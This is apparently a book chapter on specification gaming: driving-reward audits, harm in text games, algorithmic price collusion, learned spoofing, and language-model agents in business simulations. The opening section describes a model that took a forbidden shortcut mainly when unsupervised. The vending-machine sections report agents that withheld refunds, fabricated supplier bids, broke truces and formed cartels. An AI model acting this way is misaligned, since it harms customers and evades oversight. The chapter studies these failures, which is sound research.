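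Their figures suggest that the largest model came close to doing that. With 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached a visible return of about 25 and a hidden one of about 10. With 14 billion, the returns were about 40 and 25. Both gaps are about 15 points, which is what the hidden 30-point penalty would average if the model took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode, since half of all episodes are unsupervised. But a model that also took the shortcut under supervision would have an average visible return below 35, because it would earn under 50 in unsupervised episodes and under 20 in supervised ones. To reach 40, the largest model must usually have taken the long way when the supervisor was there.

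In this world, the larger model earned a higher hidden score, unlike the larger networks in the traffic simulator. It did so by learning when the penalty applied, and it still took the forbidden route when nobody was watching. Çağatan and Zhao had to stop the 14-billion-parameter runs before training had fully settled, so longer runs could change these numbers.

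## Audits of the rewards used to train simulated cars

Pan and colleagues needed many training runs to produce the car that never joined the highway, but a calculation with eleven cars was enough to explain why a reward for average speed favoured stranding it. An audit of a reward function consists entirely of such calculations, so it doesn't require training an agent. The auditor takes a published formula, imagines a few drives, adds up the reward each would earn and checks whether the ranking makes sense.

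In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues audited the rewards used in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the auditors had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

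### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five in the table is faulty, while failing any of the last three is only a warning sign.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse earns more than a better one |
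| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than staying parked, at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that earns reward |
| Missing attributes | The formula has no term for something people care about |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved well |
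| Incomplete description | The publication leaves out part of the task's definition |

All eight research teams that told the auditors how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They picked some terms, trained an agent, and changed the weights or terms until they liked the result. This probably explains why the auditors found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the formula. But a reward tuned this way suits one algorithm and one length of training, and may fail with a better algorithm or a longer run.

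### Hints about how to drive

Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping. Some rewards penalised a car for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes or steering at all. Others gave points for overtaking. Most of these rewards encourage sensible driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

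A legitimate goal such as saving fuel can also conflict with safety, but if the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, trading some of one for the other makes the drive better overall. Staying in the centre of the lane has no value of its own, so an agent that gives up something valuable for it makes the drive worse.

Eight of the ten rewards that the auditors studied in depth were shaped. None of the eight papers separated the hints from the true goal or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Only two acknowledged shaping the reward. One of these, on a racing game, reported that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

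### A crash against a parked car

To test the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume that everybody involved would prefer the parked car. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The table lists the undiscounted estimates.

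| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, paid by distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, paid by speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving at a set target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
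| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The paper gives the return for a crash in the crowd task as −515.71, but its formula yields about −2,342. Only the second value fits the paper's later results.

The crash usually scores higher because the car collects reward until impact. In the task that rewards speed, a car travelling at 60 km/h earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian is less than it earns in a fifth of a second. The racing game is a special case, since nobody would hold it to the safety standards of a real road.

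In every row, though, completing the trip earns the most, so none of these rewards favors crashing when the car can reach its destination safely. The wrong order matters when the car cannot yet drive safely or when something blocks its way.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second situation with a hypothetical car stuck behind an obstacle. A human driver would wait, but this car, like the van in the traffic jam, may lose fewer points by crashing. The roundabout reward in the table has the same fault. A stationary car loses 1 point per second, while a collision loses 10 points and ends the episode, so a blocked car with more than ten seconds left loses fewer points by driving into the obstacle than by waiting.

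### The indifference point

The junction and crowd rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, but they could still favour a car that crashes far too often. Let success be worth U_s, a crash U_c and staying parked U_i. A car that crashes on a share p of its trips averages (1 − p) × U_s + p × U_c. Setting this equal to U_i and solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

p = (U_s − U_i) / (U_s − U_c).

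If success is worth 100 points, a crash −100 and staying parked 0, then p, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score, is one half. A car that crashes on 49% of its trips averages 2 points per trip, so it scores higher than a car that never leaves. The formula for p is the threshold-penalty formula solved for the crash rate instead of the penalty.

In the junction task, the car loses 0.01 points per step, gains 1 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues' estimates in the table put the total score at 0.8 for a safe crossing, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. Trying to cross therefore scores higher on average than staying put if the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its attempts, which is (0.8 + 1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1), so a car that crashed on one attempt in seven would still score higher than one that never moved.

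The result depends on the episode's time limit and the discount factor. The parked car loses 1 point because the episode ends after 20 seconds. Some versions of the task, in which other objects block the car's view, allow 60 seconds. The parked car then loses 3 points, and if nothing else changes, the indifference point rises to about 35%. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used in training, the indifference point for the 20-second version falls to about 13%.

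The crowd reward is the strictest of the nine, with an indifference point of 3.8%. But its trips are only about 40 metres long, so Knox and colleagues converted the rates into distances. The crowd reward ranks driving above parking as long as the car covers more than about 1 km per crash. For the junction reward, the threshold is only 0.11 km. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's rate by 37 to account for alcohol. Even the crowd reward would rank driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

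This comparison is rough because the human figures count police-reported crashes over all kinds of driving, whereas the simulated trips consist almost entirely of the difficult parts. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites human rates ranging from one crash per 800,000 km across the United States to one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Even with the San Francisco rate, the gap is more than 20,000 times, so the conclusion holds despite the rough estimates.

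### Why a designer may want a low penalty

Raising the penalty for crashing, the obvious repair, can stop a car from learning to drive. If a beginner crashes on 60% of its trips, and the reward is 100 points for success and −100 for a crash, it averages −20 and can improve its score at once by staying parked. It then gets no practice, much like the wolf that ran into rocks instead of hunting. If the designer lowers the penalty to 50, the same beginner averages +10 and has a reason to keep driving.

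The designer would need a penalty of almost a million points to put the indifference point at one crash in 10,000 trips, and with that penalty the beginner would average about −600,000 points.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports that agents trained on collision penalties, with no reward for making progress, drove at near-zero speeds. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that a simulated driver would brake to a standstill to prevent collisions. Its designers added a minimum speed, low enough that the car could still stop in time with gentle braking.

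A low crash penalty solves the learning problem by changing the objective, and the change remains after the car has learned to drive. Suppose the car now crashes on 1% of its trips, and a more aggressive style would gain 1.8 points per trip but double the crash rate. With a penalty of 100, each extra crash turns +100 into −100, so the extra crashes lower the average score by 2 points per trip, which is more than the style gains. With a penalty of 50, they lower it by only 1.5 points, so training favours the aggressive style.

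Penalizing the car for standing still has a similar effect, because it lowers U_i and so raises the indifference point. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, subtracts points at every step to keep the car from idling or spinning. *ParkingWorld* (2026) gives 50 points for parking successfully and subtracts 50 for a collision and 3 for running out of time. With these figures alone, the indifference point is 53%, and a further penalty for getting stuck raises it.

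Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer first set a true penalty that matches the risk people accept on real roads, then start training with a much smaller one and raise it to its full value as the car improves. Starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well would also help. They leave it to later work to show that cars can learn this way.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Two reviews from 2025 describe much the same habits in reward design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that designers still typically build the reward by adding up weighted terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that reliance on sparse or poorly shaped rewards is pervasive and that experiments usually try only a few handmade versions. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models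 for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a bonus for speed and a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites the audit's findings on risk and preference order, and responds by ranking the goals of driving instead of adding them together.

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. They write a reward as code, receive a report on the agent it produced, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots and finds that the robots can score well through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. One robot that had to scratch a patient's itch earned a good score on the benchmark's reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A separate score for patients' preferences reflected the problem.

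### What the trained cars did

An audit shows which behaviour a reward function favours, but a car trained with that reward may behave differently. Knox and colleagues note that most of the papers using shaped rewards that they studied in depth did not compare policies by their return, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

The reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used to train simulated cars would fail the parked-car check badly. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, which does not end the episode. It can therefore crash once on every trip and still average 0.25, against 0 for staying parked. But a trip without a collision scores 1, and after training on recorded traffic scenes, 99.8% of the cars reached their goals in new scenes and only 0.44% collided. They were still far less safe than human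 drivers. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so if a car covers 100 metres in that time, it crashes about once every 23 km.

A heavier penalty does not guarantee fewer crashes. Abouelazm and colleagues made a safe crossing worth at least 50 points more than a collision, but with a fairly standard reward, their cars crashed in 36% to 63% of test runs, depending on the traffic. Adding a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles lowered the crash rate to between 20% and 39%. Since crashing never earned a higher reward than crossing safely, these cars probably lacked skill or useful feedback. They also had to drive using camera and laser data, while those of Cornelisse and colleagues received the positions of nearby vehicles directly. Comparing the two sets of crash rates is therefore not a fair test of the rewards.

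Other faults do show up in trained behaviour. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real vehicle. Their simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and went round the line.

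The published formula helps to explain this. At the settings used for testing, a car loses 1 point for crossing the line. It loses about 0.25 points per second for driving against the direction of a lane, if the simulator applies that penalty in the oncoming lane. Any detour shorter than four seconds therefore loses fewer points than crossing the line, and is quicker than waiting for green.

The reward also had no term for stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from yield signs and the researchers did not want cars to stop needlessly. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was no vehicle the car had to yield to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Most of the cars had learned to yield without a specific reward for it, presumably because collisions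 lost points.

The 19 publications describe research prototypes, so these audits don't show how safe any car on public roads is. A company may use a different reward, add separate safety software or not train its cars by reinforcement learning at all.

Researchers can test an audit by recording its warnings before training and comparing them with the results. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for robots that handle objects. Its check scores the untrained robot's attempts with the proposed reward and gives a warning if attempts on the wrong object score higher on average than the competing attempts. Training on the proposed reward led to more wrong-object attempts than training on the correct reward when the check had given a warning, but not otherwise. Knox and colleagues did not run such a test on the nine driving rewards.

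## Harm to other players in text games, shared resources and markets

When other players are involved, an agent can harm them while doing what its owner wants. If a shop wants only profit and rewards its pricing program for profit, the proxy reward matches the intended objective, but high prices still hurt customers. The reward leaves out the interests of third parties, whom the owner may not want to protect. This differs from a reward that favours crashing a simulated car, which defeats the designer's own aim.

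### Text adventures with labels for harm

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. The game's code lists every act it can respond to, so people can label the harmful ones in advance. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues did this for 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking the morally significant acts.

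Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is rated 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. An act counts as bad if it is wrong in some respect under at least one of five legal and moral traditions, even if the circumstances might justify it.

The games' points often conflict with these labels. The player earns points for gruesomely killing a lizard in one scene but none for helping an old man in another. According to the labels, 17.2% of the actions that earn points in expert players' walkthroughs are immoral.

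Hendrycks and colleagues trained agents with the games' points as their only reward. A language model suggested commands, and the agents learned which ones earned points through Q-learning, the method used by the agent that ignored the off-switch in the gridworld. Harm in the table is the total severity of bad acts towards others in an episode of up to 100 actions.

| Player | Harm per episode | Share of available points |
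|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the suggested commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained for points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Trained for points, steered by a moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Trained for points, steered by the labels themselves | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough of the whole game | 14.12 | 100% |

The trained agent did 14% more harm than the random one and earned about four times as many points, but this is weak evidence that harm helped it score. It did the most harm in the game Starcross, where its average score was slightly below zero. Starcross alone adds 0.43 to the trained agent's average harm, which is more than the difference in average harm between the two agents. In games like this, the agent apparently did harm because the scoring did not discourage it, not because harm earned points.

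The moral classifier is a second language model, trained on people's judgements of short everyday situations. It rates each command, and if the rating passes a threshold, the program subtracts so much from the command's estimated value that the agent almost never picks it. Hendrycks and colleagues report in one passage that this reduced harm by 64%, but their tables show a reduction of 39%. More than half of the reduction came from two games, Starcross and Moonmist. The agent's score barely fell.

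Steering agents by the labels removed nearly all the harm because it worked as a ban on bad acts. Using the same labels to subtract half a point from the reward for each bad act reduced harm only to 1.26. But none of these agents got far into the games. The expert walkthroughs include few unnecessary bad acts and still have a harm score of 14.12, so finishing the games seems to require some harm, and a ban might lose agents more points as they get further.

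In *MACHIAVELLI*, a collection of 134 games released in 2023, players choose from a menu instead of typing commands. Its labels mark 13 kinds of violation, such as deception, killing and spying, as well as when the player gains power or makes other characters worse off. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard labels as the combined judgement of a group of experts.

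In text games, some harm earns points directly. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, mention an achievement called "Kill a Wish", which requires the player to be very mean to a child. In another game, the player has to eliminate a hunter and can shoot him moments after he threatens to kill the player, which a count of killings does not distinguish from unprovoked murder.

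The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original tests, agents trained for reward without ethical guardrails achieved the most and behaved worst. Mujtaba and colleagues trained new agents on ten of the games, one agent per game, and measured violations on a scale where the random player scores 100.

| Player | Violations | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 12.0% |
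| Trained for points | 162 | 29.7% |
| Trained for points with an "artificial conscience" | 106 | 27.7% |
| Trained for points, then steered at half strength | 100 | 15.6% |

Part of the 62% increase may come from longer games, since a random player can reach a bad ending early and so have fewer chances to do harm. But the agent with the artificial conscience, which works much like the moral classifier, earned nearly as many points with only 6% more violations than the random player. Most of the extra harm was therefore unnecessary. It raised the score by about 2 percentage points, which was enough for the agent to learn it because the reward did not penalize harm.

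The last row gives the results of steering the agent only after training. Mujtaba and colleagues mixed the finished agent's choices with those of a classifier that detected one kind of violation at a time. This removed the excess violations but cut the score by nearly half. Agents steered away from killing also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered these as milder alternatives.

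Swoboda and Lauwaert report that the artificial conscience increased deception, betrayal and trespassing in the original tests. In the ten games of the later study, it greatly reduced deception and trespassing, so which harms it reduces seems to depend on the games.

### Two players and a field of apples

In text adventures, the other characters follow a script. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind instead put two learning agents in the same game in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In the game, called Gathering, each player earns 1 point per apple, and a picked apple grows back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points in itself.

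A hypothetical example shows when attacking a rival benefits the attacker. Suppose one apple appears every 10 steps and two players share the apples equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per step. An attacker that spends 10 steps aiming gives up 0.5 apples. If the attack removes the rival for 25 steps, the attacker collects 2.5 apples in that time instead of 1.25, for a net gain of 0.75. If the rival is gone for only 5 steps, the attacker collects an extra 0.25 apples, which is less than it gave up. If apples grow back faster than two players can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the rival.

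After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time. Agents that gave more weight to future points also attacked more, since an attack takes time now and brings apples later.

Leibo and colleagues also measured whether attacking raised an agent's score. They took peaceful policies from the easy settings and aggressive ones from the harsh settings, and matched them against each other. When the scores formed a social dilemma, it was usually a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which attacking scores higher whatever the rival does, but two attackers each score lower than two peaceful players. This comparison of harmful and safe policies under the same reward, which many reports omit, makes Gathering one of the better documented cases.

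In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, and a joint capture is worth more than a lone one. With the same learning method, the wolves hunted together more as the bonus for a joint capture or the reward distance grew. Some wolves met first, then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

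Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning each behavior. Attacking in Gathering is harder than picking apples peacefully because the agent has to aim at a moving rival it could otherwise almost ignore. Hunting as a team in Wolfpack is harder than hunting alone because the wolves have to coordinate as well as find the prey. In both games, the larger networks could learn the harder skill, which earned more reward. Similarly, only the larger networks in the traffic simulator learned to strand a car on the ramp.

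Press coverage of the experiment focused on "aggressive" AI. Leibo and colleagues do describe the policies learned under scarcity as "highly aggressive", but they measure aggression as the rate at which an agent fires its beam while both players are present, and the term does not imply that the agents feel anger. Headlines about aggression also leave out that the agents fired less often when apples were plentiful, and that agents with larger networks cooperated more in Wolfpack.

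Cooperation can also cause harm. In Wolfpack, it benefits the wolves at the expense of the prey, whose interests are not part of the wolves' reward. Similarly, two shops can cooperate by both keeping their prices high, which makes their customers pay more.

### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Emilio Calvano and colleagues set up such a pair of shops in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), then tested how the collusion works.

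Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and a separate Q-learning agent sets each firm's price. In every period each agent picks one of 15 prices, and buyers favour the cheaper product. Each agent is rewarded with its own firm's profit. Each agent remembers only the price each firm charged in the previous period, so its table has 15 × 15 = 225 states. The agents cannot send each other messages.

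If neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. On a scale where the first price is 0 and the second is 1, the trained agents averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78. The demand formula shows what that means for everybody:

| | Competitive price | Learned price |
|---|---|---|
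| Price | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| Units sold by both firms | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Profit per firm | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Benefit to buyers, after paying | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The buyers lose about 0.27 per period, and the two firms together gain about 0.20. An auditor who compared the agents' reward with what their owners want would find no fault in it unless the auditor also counted the buyers' losses.

Calvano and colleagues also argued that the agents keep prices high by punishing each other. The researchers forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. In the replication, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both prices recovered in 1,006. The price cut gained the first firm 0.035 in profit but led to later losses of 0.208.

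Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept these results but doubt that the drop is a punishment. When they forced an agent to raise its price, its rival usually cut its own price in the same way, as other researchers had already found. In 89% of pairs, the policies lead back to the same prices from all 225 states, so prices would recover after any disturbance. When the trained agents faced an opponent programmed to keep its price high until it was undercut, and low permanently after that, 77% undercut it within four periods.

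The single price cut was also a poor test of whether cheating pays. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible reply to each partner's fixed policy and found that it would raise an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that trained until their policies stopped changing, the average gain was still 10.4%. These agents are under-trained, like the wolves that ran into rocks. Customers suffer as a result, since each firm would probably undercut the other more if it had learned how. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that firms can also settle on high prices without any pattern of reward and punishment.

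Buyers pay the same high prices whatever the cause. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that high prices, not the rules that produce them, harm consumers. The cause does matter to regulators, because they would look for threats if threats kept prices high, and would otherwise just monitor prices.

In a real market, this training would take years. The replication trained each pair for 2 million periods, which would take 3.8 years if the firms changed prices every minute and 228 years if they changed them every hour. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) concludes that Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market. A firm could train its agent in a simulator first, but the agent would then face a rival it had never trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and switched learning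 off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In a similar test, Calvano and colleagues left learning on, and their agents partly recovered after tens of thousands of further periods. At one price per minute, that would take weeks, so new pairings delay the problem but may not prevent it.

The choice of 15 prices also helps the agents. With 50 prices the index was 0.33, and with 200 it was 0.23. But all agents trained for the same number of periods, so those with more prices had much less practice in each state, and longer training might narrow the gap. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing, although most experiments on collusion use it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes how language models can fix prices too.

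### Traders that hold back together

Learning agents can also cooperate at somebody else's expense in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji build a theoretical model of speculators with private information about an asset's value, then replace those speculators with learning agents. Yang (2025), who discussed the work at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading game devised by Albert Kyle in 1985.

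A speculator who knows that a share is worth more than its price wants to buy it, but large orders push the price up and reveal the information. Speculators would therefore all earn more if they all traded cautiously, but each is tempted to trade a little more than the others. The learning agents kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. According to Dou and colleagues, this also makes the market less efficient, meaning that prices reflect the true value of assets less accurately. The speculators' reward does not account for the effect on other people who rely on those prices.

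Two mechanisms produced the high profits. In a *price-trigger strategy*, the agents hold back while the price stays within a normal range. If it moves too far, they trade aggressively for a while, because such a move suggests that one of them has stopped holding back. The other mechanism, which Dou and colleagues called "biased learning" in 2023, needs no threat of retaliation, because the agents' learning errors are enough to keep them from trading more competitively. The debate about the pricing agents is over the same two explanations.

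Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which to him means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. He asks how there can be a secret agreement when the researchers deny that there was any agreement. His objection is fair as a point about language and perhaps about law, but it does not refute the finding that the agents earned more than they would have under competition.

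### A trader that discovered spoofing

*Spoofing* means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to give other traders a false impression of demand. It is illegal in the United States, where one case was settled for $920 million in 2020. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether an agent trained only for profit would discover spoofing.

The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast traders. The fast traders predicted prices from the list of waiting orders. A spoofer can exploit them by buying shares and then placing further buy orders slightly below the best current offer. The fast traders mistake those orders for real demand and push the price up, and the spoofer then sells its shares and cancels the orders.

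Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a detector, which gives each sequence of 20 orders a score between 0 and 1. He then trained Q-learning agents whose reward was their trading profit minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. The table shows average results per simulated day. Its last column excludes the fast trader nearest the exchange.

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result per fast trader |
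|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy, sell or wait | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Can also place and cancel waiting orders | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| The same, with lower rewards for suspicious trades | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| The same, with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The second agent learned to spoof without any encouragement, and made about 150 times as much profit as the agent that could not spoof. With smaller orders it earned even more, up to $121,000 a day. Byrd knew that spoofing would work in this market because his program had already profited from it. But the learning agent had to put the sequence together from separate actions, none of which is suspicious in itself.

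Gains and losses in the simulation almost cancel out, so the figures show where the money went. The ten fast traders lost a combined $7 million or so a day. The spoofing agent gained less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the ordinary traders, whom the fast traders could no longer exploit. A regulator who judged the harm by the agent's profit would therefore underestimate the fast traders' losses by a factor of more than 100.

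The guided agents earned about a third as much as the unguided one and had far lower detector scores. Byrd concludes that they made good profits without learning to spoof. The last column casts some doubt on this, because the fast traders still lost almost 50 times as much against the guided agents as against the agent that could not spoof. The guided agents may have found a way to mislead these traders that the detector missed. Byrd concedes that the guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises, and he trained the detector on the behaviour of a single hand-written program.

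*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) cites earlier work by Mizuta in which an algorithm modelled on evolution discovered another kind of manipulation. It was a form of "pump and dump", where a trader drives a price up and then sells to those who follow.

An honest firm that might be fined for its agent's trades wants more than trading profit, so Byrd's reward is misspecified for that firm, unlike the reward of the pricing agents. But spoofing legally requires an intention to cancel the order, and under the regulator's guidance, trading that is only reckless does not count. Byrd infers that a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident may not be breaking the law. Installing a detector would reduce the agent's profit by about two thirds and benefit the firm's competitors, so Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require detectors.

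## Language-model agents in simulated businesses and towns

Unlike the spoofing agent, which learned from its profits in the market where it traded, a language model such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini has already finished training when the simulation begins. At each turn, a program sends the model text describing its goal, its situation and the actions it can take, known as *tools*. The model replies with the name of a tool, the simulator carries out the action, and the result is included in the next text. The agent may keep notes and reread them, so its behaviour can change over a long run, but no learning algorithm makes profitable actions more frequent.

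Reinforcement learning was usually part of the model's earlier training, in which developers reward models for, for example, answers that people prefer or code that passes tests. In the simulator, the goal is a written instruction, such as to maximise profit. Researchers use the agent's bank balance only to rank the models, though it resembles a return in reinforcement learning. If the agent cheats a customer, it may be following the instruction, repeating a habit from training or imitating something people have written. Researchers cannot tell which by calculating the profit from cheating.

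### A year with a vending machine

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 language models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and told them to maximise profit. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), they neither told the agents to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it, and they found a "broad pattern" of misconduct. Some agents did not pay refunds they owed. Others colluded on prices, which much simpler pricing programs had learned to do by trial and error.

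The business also had to pay for the agent's thinking, which pushed agents towards dismissing refund requests without checking them. Suppose customers ask for $2 back, half of the claims are genuine, and checking a claim costs 30 cents in thinking. An agent that checks every claim and pays the genuine ones spends an average of $1.30 per claim, so ignoring claims is more profitable unless each ignored claim loses the business more than $1.30 in later sales. If thinking were free, the threshold would be $1.

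Soltes told the Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to maximise profit. A language model's written reasoning can support such a claim, an advantage over a Q-learning agent's table of numbers. In the off-switch gridworld, for instance, Qwen's reasoning showed that its safe move was a mistake. But a model may write a reason that did not cause its action.

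Like the vase robot, these agents had no instruction forbidding the harm they did. But unlike the robot, a language model was trained on a lot of text about refunds and price-fixing, and it can usually explain why cheating a customer is wrong. Its misconduct is therefore harder to attribute to a gap in its instructions.

Language models also tend to obey when someone does tell them to be dishonest. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that the models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Written prohibitions usually reduced this without eliminating it.

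### Record profits and broken agreements

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs a similar test called Vending-Bench 2. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and answer customers. It is scored only on its final bank balance. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average of $11,181.87 over five runs, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model also made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds.

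Opus 5 earned its record running a business on its own, but it made and broke its truces with rivals in the Arena version, where several agents sell at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the Arena round of 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round and did not win, although a headline on the news site RuntimeWire said that it had colluded "to win".

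The record therefore cannot show that breaking agreements is profitable. An agent that breaks a deal may gain some sales but lose a partner. Finding out which effect was larger would require rerunning the round with an Opus 5 that kept its agreements.

Earlier Claude models offer a rough comparison. Futurism reported in February 2026 that in one run, Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it, and sold chocolate bars to desperate rivals at a large markup. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in May, Opus 4.8, given the same goal, still joined price cartels, but less often. The testers found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking, though the model also performed worse. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier ones, with price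 cartels in nine of 12 runs.

Opus 4.8 and the earlier models had the same goal, so the instruction alone cannot explain the deception. The comparison is also weak evidence that honesty loses money, because the models differ in many other ways, including their skill at running a business. A better test would be to run one model twice, with and without the option of deceiving anyone, and compare the balances.

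Andon Labs thinks the models misbehave because their training environment rewarded them for it, and that they then justify the behaviour to themselves. This is plausible, but Andon Labs did not train these models, and a vending-machine test cannot show which actions their training rewarded.

TechFeed contrasts the Arena result with Anthropic's announcement that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both can be true, because a model may rarely deceive across a wide range of tests and still do so in a competition where only money counts.

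### A town where residents could steal and burn

Emergence AI, a start-up that sells software for building AI agents, has tested language models in simulated societies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a small town, each with ten agents and a planned run of 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for voting, writing blogs, hugging, punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

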